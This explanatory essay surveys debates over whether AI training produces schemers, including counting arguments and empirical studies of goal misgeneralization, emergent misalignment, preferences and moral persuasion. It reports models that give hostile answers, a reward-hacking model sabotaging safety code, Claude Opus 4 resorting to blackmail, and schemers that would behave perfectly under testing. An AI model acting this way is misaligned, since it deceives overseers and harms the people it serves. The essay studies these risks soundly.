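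These results refute any argument that goes directly from "most functions that fit the data do X" to "training will probably produce X", but they don't show that training avoids schemers. Goldstein's experiment also shows that developers can get a badly behaved network if they reward the wrong thing.

### Does a network have a slot for its goal?

You could try to save the original argument by treating goals differently from behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If an AI's goal is stored separately from its general ability to achieve goals, the goal explains its behaviour. You could then give equal probabilities to goals but not to behaviours, and the parody about addition would no longer apply.

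Belrose and Pope reject this picture, which they call goal realism. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that we say it has a goal when that conveniently summarizes what it does. They also think a separate slot for goals would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep knowledge that doesn't help with its present task but might serve some other goal.

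Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They think a powerful version would be more likely to find a plan that exploits the second program's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, than to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The system would select plans by their risk of a lawsuit, but its behaviour would not amount to a clever campaign against lawsuits.

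The example shows that finding an objective inside a system doesn't tell you what the whole system will do, but it doesn't rule out AIs that pursue a goal flexibly. Carlsmith replied that if he buys a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York, his goal helps explain the purchase. One of the critics later clarified that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

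Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In the frog's normal surroundings, both aims lead to the same behaviour. They conclude that evolution didn't need to select one aim over the other, and that training likewise only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet. But the difference would matter if someone rolled lead pellets past the frog. Belrose and Pope accept that how AIs will behave in unfamiliar situations is still a major open question.

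They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting one argument for scheming can't justify so low a number, because scheming could still be likely for other reasons. They do offer some evidence about training itself. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as the inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly on noticing a chance to escape. This evidence is more relevant, but they only sketch it briefly.

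### Counting settings instead of functions

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of their essay, published a related memo in March 2024. He thought the counting argument for schemers was wrong to count functions. Training adjusts a network's weights, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same function.

A tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. If each weight can be 0, 1 or 2, there are nine possible settings but only four functions, which multiply the input by 0, 1, 2 or 4. The function that multiplies by 0 has a probability of 1/4 if all four functions are equally likely, but 5/9 if all nine settings are, because five of the settings include a zero.

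Turner cited some evidence that the share of a network's possible settings that produce a function is a good guide to how often training finds that function. A better argument for scheming would therefore have to estimate what share of those settings would make the network a schemer, which he considered much harder than counting functions. He also admitted that he had written two papers on irrelevant counting arguments himself.

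Turner said that giving up the counting argument should make scheming seem much less likely. This is true for people who had relied on that argument, but not for people who had other reasons to expect scheming. He also limited his conclusion to language models trained mainly on text and then adjusted lightly. He still worried that people would turn AIs into autonomous agents and give them large projects, and developers now train many models to work on long tasks by themselves.

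### Where did Bob have lunch?

Carlsmith replied that his report included two arguments that depend on the path training takes. In one, a model acquires a goal early in training that merely tends to go with high scores. Once it understands that it is in training, it realises that scheming would protect this goal. In the other, training changes the model's goal to the nearest one that gets the highest score, which may be a schemer's goal. He accepted that both arguments rely partly on how many goals can lead to scheming, but denied that they simply restate the counting argument.

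Carlsmith also defended a looser kind of counting. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing else, you should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. Then you learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have led you to expect a cinema trip instead, but Carlsmith doesn't think that mistake tells you much about where Bob ate. Similarly, the fact that networks don't memorise is not, by itself, strong evidence that they won't scheme.

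He is right that one failure doesn't make counts worthless. In his example, a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many people there eat Chinese food, so the number is evidence about what a typical resident chooses. But possible goals exist whether or not training ever produces them, so their number is no evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

Carlsmith also asked what his critics would use instead of the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, most of us would start by giving any particular resident a chance of about one in 1,000. This works fairly well because a detective could list the residents, whereas nobody has an agreed list of goals. Still, he has a point that people sometimes have to decide before they have good evidence. He agreed that learning what training favours can quickly outweigh any count.

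### Giving shorter descriptions more weight

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on learned optimization, agreed that nobody should count functions. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he started instead from a computer that reads its program from a tape on which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This leads to Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs.

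This version avoids the parody about addition. A table of arbitrary answers to all 100 million problems would take up about 179 megabytes, whereas a program that adds two numbers is very short. A network that selected functions this way would almost certainly learn to add.

Belrose and Pope had tried a second parody, in which a network gives the right answers in training and the same simple answer, such as zero, to everything else. But this network would still have to store the 992 training problems or their answers, which would take many thousands of bits. Carlsmith similarly objected that a sudden switch to a different function didn't seem simple.

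The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in the same discussion that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. He imagined a specification consisting of "The goal is" followed by a blank, which is filled by whatever random bits are in memory. Leaving the goal open makes the specification short and also lets it cover a huge number of goals. If a human-friendly goal needs 100 particular bits in the blank, the chance of getting it is about one in 10³⁰.

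MIRI argued in 2013 that even an idealised version of human preferences would take a long description. Friendly goals could therefore be rare even if we give simpler goals more weight. Another participant in the discussion agreed that any counting argument needs a measure, but thought most goals would be misaligned under every reasonable one.

Byrnes also argued that success at addition might not reassure us. Training penalizes a network for wrong sums, but a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal, so its score doesn't show what that goal is. If he is right, good performance in training is very weak evidence against scheming.

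One critic replied that they saw no reason why results about programs on a tape should apply to neural networks. This is the main weakness of the description-length argument. The length of a description depends on the language you use, and a model that has learned from human writing already has some grasp of ideas such as honesty and helpfulness, so a short description may be enough to specify them.

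This makes friendly goals easier to specify but doesn't make them likely. If a model has about a million concepts, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits. If nothing favoured "helpfulness", its chance of being picked would be one in a million. But training would only have to supply those 20 bits, which is much less information than it would take to describe human values from nothing.

In another experiment from the discussion, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end. The AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange strategies would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes replied that such a simple system couldn't scheme, and that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence of doom if AIs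 weren't going to scheme for other reasons. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether training will produce AIs that can plan this kind of deception.

### Legs on a clever animal

Commenters on the May 2026 post returned to whether a count can at least give us a starting point. One argued that people who value human happiness don't need to know the correct measure, because friendly minds would be rare under almost any measure. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". It assumes we can count measures fairly, which raises the same problem as counting minds.

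The commenter then asked whether we should give a 50% chance to an AI that spends its time making anime cat-girls, since we are ignorant about that too. The author said no, and added that ignorance doesn't justify 50% for anything. The commenter offered an imaginary bet in which you win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. Anyone who accepts must have some idea of the odds, but accepting shows only that they put the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion.

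The commenter's own method was to start from the count and then adjust for training. A random network that was superintelligent would have an absurdly small chance of being friendly. Learning from human data might raise this to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. The commenter stressed that these numbers were only illustrations. This is Bayes's rule, written for odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

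If the odds that a mind is friendly start at one to a million, evidence that favours friendliness by a million to one brings them to even. Starting from a count of possible minds therefore does no harm if you then use good evidence about training. The hard part is measuring how strong that evidence is, and friendly behaviour adds almost nothing to it if a scheming AI would behave the same way.

The author replied with an example from biology, suggesting that of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Someone who knew only this would be surprised that so many intelligent animals have legs. But natural selection produced legs again and again because moving around helps animals find food and escape danger.

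Gyges uses biology in a similar way, comparing counting arguments about AI with the creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare to have evolved. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution didn't have to find each of them from scratch. Gyges thinks AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data and move to similar designs, which they can study as they go.

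Both examples show that something very rare in the whole space can be common among the results of a particular process, but they don't show that friendliness will be common. Natural selection favoured legs because they helped animals survive, and it favoured venom for the same reason. The 2026 post accepts this, saying that nobody really knows how hard it is to create a process that reliably selects for AIs that don't kill us. Gyges also accepts that incautious developers could cause a disaster.

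The author thought counts of possible minds should still give us some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train real systems. The commenter compared the counts to a growing mole with blurred edges, which should worry you before any test. But doctors worry about such moles because they have seen how many turned out to be cancer, and we have no similar record of superintelligent AIs.

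### Counting what training produces

A valid counting argument would take its probabilities from the training process. Developers start a network with random weights and show it examples in a partly random order, so the same method can give different results each time. For a particular method, the probability of a trait is

P(trait) = the share of possible training runs that produce a model with the trait, giving likelier runs more weight

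If a company trained a model 100 times with different random starts and 30 of the resulting models had a dangerous habit, it could reasonably estimate the chance that the next one will have it at about 30%. This is also a counting argument, but it is based on a sample of what the training method actually produces.

Researchers can't apply this directly to a future superintelligence, because nobody knows how developers will train it. Running the largest training jobs 100 times would also be too expensive, so researchers would have to use smaller models or, as Turner suggests, estimate how much of the space of possible weights leads to each kind of behaviour. For scheming, they would need a way to recognise a schemer that behaves perfectly in every test.

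## What kinds of minds does training produce?

Researchers can't sample future AIs, but they can study today's trained networks. Recent experiments test whether different networks represent the world in similar ways, whether they state similar preferences, whether their goals stay the same in new situations, and whether moral arguments influence them.

### Do separate networks picture the world alike?

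A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which you can think of as the coordinates of a point. Inputs the network treats as similar get points close together, so a photo of a spaniel might land near a photo of a terrier and far from one of a bridge. Researchers call this arrangement the network's representation.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's comparison of the things we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave. Under the hypothesis, photos and sentences are like those shadows, and a good enough network trained on either will learn a model of the reality that produced them.

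To compare two networks, the researchers gave both the same items and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If the two lists share six neighbours, the item scores 0.6, and the two networks' score is the average over all items. The researchers compared 78 vision models this way and found that models that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

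Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why different networks develop similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. Minsky gave similar reasons in 1985 for expecting aliens to share some of our concepts.

However, the scores for pictures and captions reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the match is real, but the researchers leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement. They also acknowledge that people often try to build AIs that think like humans, which could make networks converge even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

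Later work found problems with the measurements. Some measures give wider networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best match between any two layers is more likely to be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

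Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a pair's similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. Better models are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but the researchers found no such likeness in how close they place them.

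*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. For each model, the researchers connected all the items with links, keeping the total length as short as possible. More capable models tended to have more links in common. When the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened.

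A more serious objection is that two networks may agree because the collection of pictures is small. A photo of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both networks because there is only one other car. In a larger collection, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

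The score for pictures and captions stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. So the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently. The researchers also tested 55 language models and found that, among the newest, those that did better on reasoning benchmarks no longer matched vision models more closely.

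Some similarity between language models doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones.

The evidence that these networks represent the world similarly is much stronger for the broad outline than for the details. The networks also learned from pictures and text that people had made or chosen, so we can't tell what a mind with a very different source of data would learn. Even identical representations wouldn't show that two networks had the same goals, because the same knowledge can serve opposing goals.

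### Do models have the same preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one each model preferred. To keep the order of the options from distorting the results, they asked each question in both orders.

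They summarised each model's answers by giving every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If the parrot has an average value of 1, another outcome has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

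This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models' preferences were also more consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options produced a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train them on overlapping text. If so, we can learn much less from their agreement than from agreement between unrelated minds. Mazeika and colleagues also found some unwelcome preferences. For example, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

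If you ask the same model directly, though, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's. The researchers treat the pattern of choices as the model's underlying values, but the two kinds of question may instead trigger different habits, which would be closer to Belrose and Pope's view of goals. The researchers tested whether the measured values predict anything else by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had valued most highly just over 60% of the time, which is much better than guessing among many paintings but leaves a lot of choices unexplained.

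Studies of moral judgement give more reason for caution. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, altered the stories, and collected 129,156 verdicts from four models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after small changes to the wording but flipped when the point of view changed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding emotional but irrelevant text could shift models' judgements by more than 30%.

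These results are compatible with the finding that models choose consistently between pairs of outcomes. A model can be consistent within each setting but differ between settings, as a politician can give one consistent set of answers to party members and another to the general public. So preferences measured with one kind of question may not predict what a model will do when it reads a long story or carries out a task.

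Models may also resemble one another in how they answer open questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the 1,250 answers formed two main groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. It finds one very common image and many different, rarer ones. It also objects that the original study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which makes the first group look alike whatever the models say, since two answers about time, for example, will both mention time. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. Changing the prompt also made answers more varied, so at least some of the sameness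 depends on how people ask. The critique doesn't settle whether the hivemind exists.

### Do trained-in goals hold in new situations?

An AI can learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations, even when its abilities carry over. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent to play a game in which the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

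"Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward on every training level, so nobody could tell from the agent's score which goal it had learned. Varying the coin's position in a few training levels worked because the two goals then earned different rewards. But the researchers already knew which two goals to separate. Developers of a general-purpose model have to think of situations in which its real goal and the intended one would lead to different behaviour.

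In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a much broader effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions, so the training had not made the model consistently malicious.

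In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples wrote the same flawed code, but its behavior didn't change more generally, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the problem. A plausible explanation is that the first model learned to behave like someone who would secretly sabotage another person's program, and such a person probably has other bad qualities.

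Follow-up work supports this explanation. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona", and could make the misbehaviour stronger or weaker by adjusting that pattern. They also found that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour.

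Those experiments used deliberately bad data. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary development. Its researchers let a model learn about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model began to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on some tasks it carried out by itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating. The experiment is still somewhat artificial, because the researchers chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on.

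The coin agent acquired an odd, narrow goal that no human player would have, while the models trained on bad code or bad advice behaved like familiar human villains. If training picked minds at random from the whole of mind design space, a few thousand flawed programs would be very unlikely to produce something so recognisable. Still, nobody intended to produce that behaviour. The same tendency to generalise can be useful, as when Anthropic's explanations of cheese preferences affected models' choices about art and transport.

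### Can a moral argument change a model's judgement?

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) reports the most detailed of the recent experiments. Wang and Koch asked eight models about 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether you may break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models answered on a seven-point scale, and Wang and Koch then pressured them in various ways and asked again. They also estimated the probability that a model gave to each answer, so they could tell when it had become less sure without changing its answer.

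In the first study, each model read a persuasive argument for a position that was a certain distance from its own. If the position was one or two points away, the model's average answer moved between 30% and 50% of the way towards it. If it was four or more points away, the average answer moved only 7% to 24% of the way. The distant positions might simply have had worse arguments, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity. Allowing for these ratings and some other features of the text changed the effect of distance by no more than 19%. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the eight models, so this check was not fully independent.)

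Wang and Koch see the smaller percentage shift toward more distant views as resistance to those views, but it is compatible with good reasoning. Moving 40% of the way to a position two points away and moving 16% of the way to one five points away are both shifts of 0.8 points. A sensible person with good reasons for an opinion might give a single short argument roughly the same limited weight, however far its conclusion was from their own view.

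The second study's results are harder to explain as reasoning. The researchers picked a position that the model had not chosen and, without giving any argument for it, told the model that this was its own previous answer, the user's answer or another AI's. GPT-4o then preferred the planted position to its original choice in 91% of trials when told it was its own, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. Newer models switched less often, preferring a position described as their own in 12% to 42% of trials. In a smaller test of four models, the word "your" accounted for most of the effect.

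The researchers then argued for the model's real first choice. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the planted positions, and the eighth kept 86%. The models had acquired these positions from a false statement about themselves.

The third study put four copies of the same model in a discussion. One gave its honest first answer, and the researchers told the other three what to argue. The two least capable models lost confidence with each additional opponent. The more capable ones generally held firm against two opponents, but some gave way against three. With three opponents, the more capable models ended up assigning their first answer a probability below 50% in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the less capable ones. Because the opponents were copies of one model arguing assigned positions, their disagreement was not the kind of evidence that three independent witnesses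 would provide.

Wang and Koch conclude that the models' patterns of resistance seem "inherited rather than rational", because people are also swayed by ownership and numbers. They note that the more capable models were also mostly newer, so either difference could explain the results. The effect of distance didn't appear for factual questions, but they tested only 17.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to respond to better arguments. The model argued about dilemmas from novels such as *Les Misérables*, each time from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, and was rewarded for arguments that won a tournament it judged itself. A logic program checked that the duties in each dilemma really conflicted, so the model couldn't win by proposing an easy compromise. The training made the model more decisive but also easier to sway, possibly because it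 was rewarded for how convincing its arguments sounded.

A better test of reasoning would vary only whether the argument is sound, keeping the conclusion, its distance from the model's view and the supposed speaker the same. A model that reasons should change its view more in response to a sound argument than to one with a hidden flaw. It should return to its earlier view when someone points out the flaw, and it should apply a principle it has accepted to cases the argument didn't cover.

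Separating arguments that supply facts from those that appeal to values would also help. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes an experiment in which one model tries to change another's opinion using either information or an appeal to the other's values. An appeal to values can work only if the listener already has values to appeal to, and the same is true of the reasons developers put in a model's constitution. A model that passed all these tests would show only that training can produce a mind open to moral argument, which Yudkowsky never denied.

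### Alien motives or human ones?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces AIs with strange preferences behind their human-like behaviour. Their main analogy is natural selection, which favoured reproduction and produced animals that enjoy ice cream. They expect that what an AI ends up wanting will be just as hard to predict from what its developers reward. They also consider a chatbot's friendliness very weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Their evidence includes a case in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and one in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

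Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all distinctly human. They have a stake in the dispute, since they co-founded the AI company Mechanize and say that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. Their point is still good, and emergent misalignment fits it well. But a model trained to imitate human writing would probably fail in human-looking ways whatever its motives were. One commenter on the essay added that alien motives are a distraction, since a human who became superintelligent might be just as dangerous.

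Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with natural selection. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like raising a child. Someone brought up in a culture where everyone thinks it is wrong to charge interest on loans will very probably think so too. Training's direct control over connections helps explain why a few altered levels could correct the coin agent. But Betley and colleagues had the same control over GPT-4o and were still surprised by the result, so being able to adjust every connection doesn't mean knowing what a change will do.

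Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can explain anything. If an AI behaves badly, this reveals its alien motives, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. They compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without evidence. They are right that the number of possible motives isn't evidence of a bad one. But the comparison is too favorable to AI, because we trust the coworker partly from long experience with other coworkers, and nobody has any experience with AIs much more capable than people.

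They added in November 2025 that millions of people were using AIs every day in unfamiliar situations, and rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about AIs powerful enough to succeed, so good behaviour by weaker ones can't refute it. But if nothing weaker AIs do could count against the prediction, their bad behaviour can't count in its favour either.

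Both sides could say in advance what they expect from the next few generations of models. The table lists some possible results that would help decide between them.

| What researchers could examine | Result favouring Yudkowsky and Soares | Result favouring Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models doing unfamiliar work with little supervision | They pursue odd ends that nobody could have guessed from their training | They behave much as their training data would lead you to expect |
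| Models whose developers have trained away a bad habit | The habit disappears from the tests and turns up elsewhere | The improvement carries over to situations that nobody tested |
| The inside of a well-behaved network | A lasting goal for which good behaviour is only a means | Motives that match the behaviour |
| Models trained in the same way from different random starts | They agree in tests and diverge when they have more freedom | They agree in both |

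Evidence is mixed on whether further training removes bad habits. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely corrected OpenAI's misaligned models, while Anthropic's cheating model learned to behave well in conversation but kept misbehaving in some of its other work. Looking inside a network would be more direct, but researchers would need a reliable way to recognise a goal there. They could test their methods by secretly training a goal into a model and asking another team to find it. If the second team could do this regularly, its failure to find a hidden goal in an ordinary model would be some evidence that the model didn't have one.
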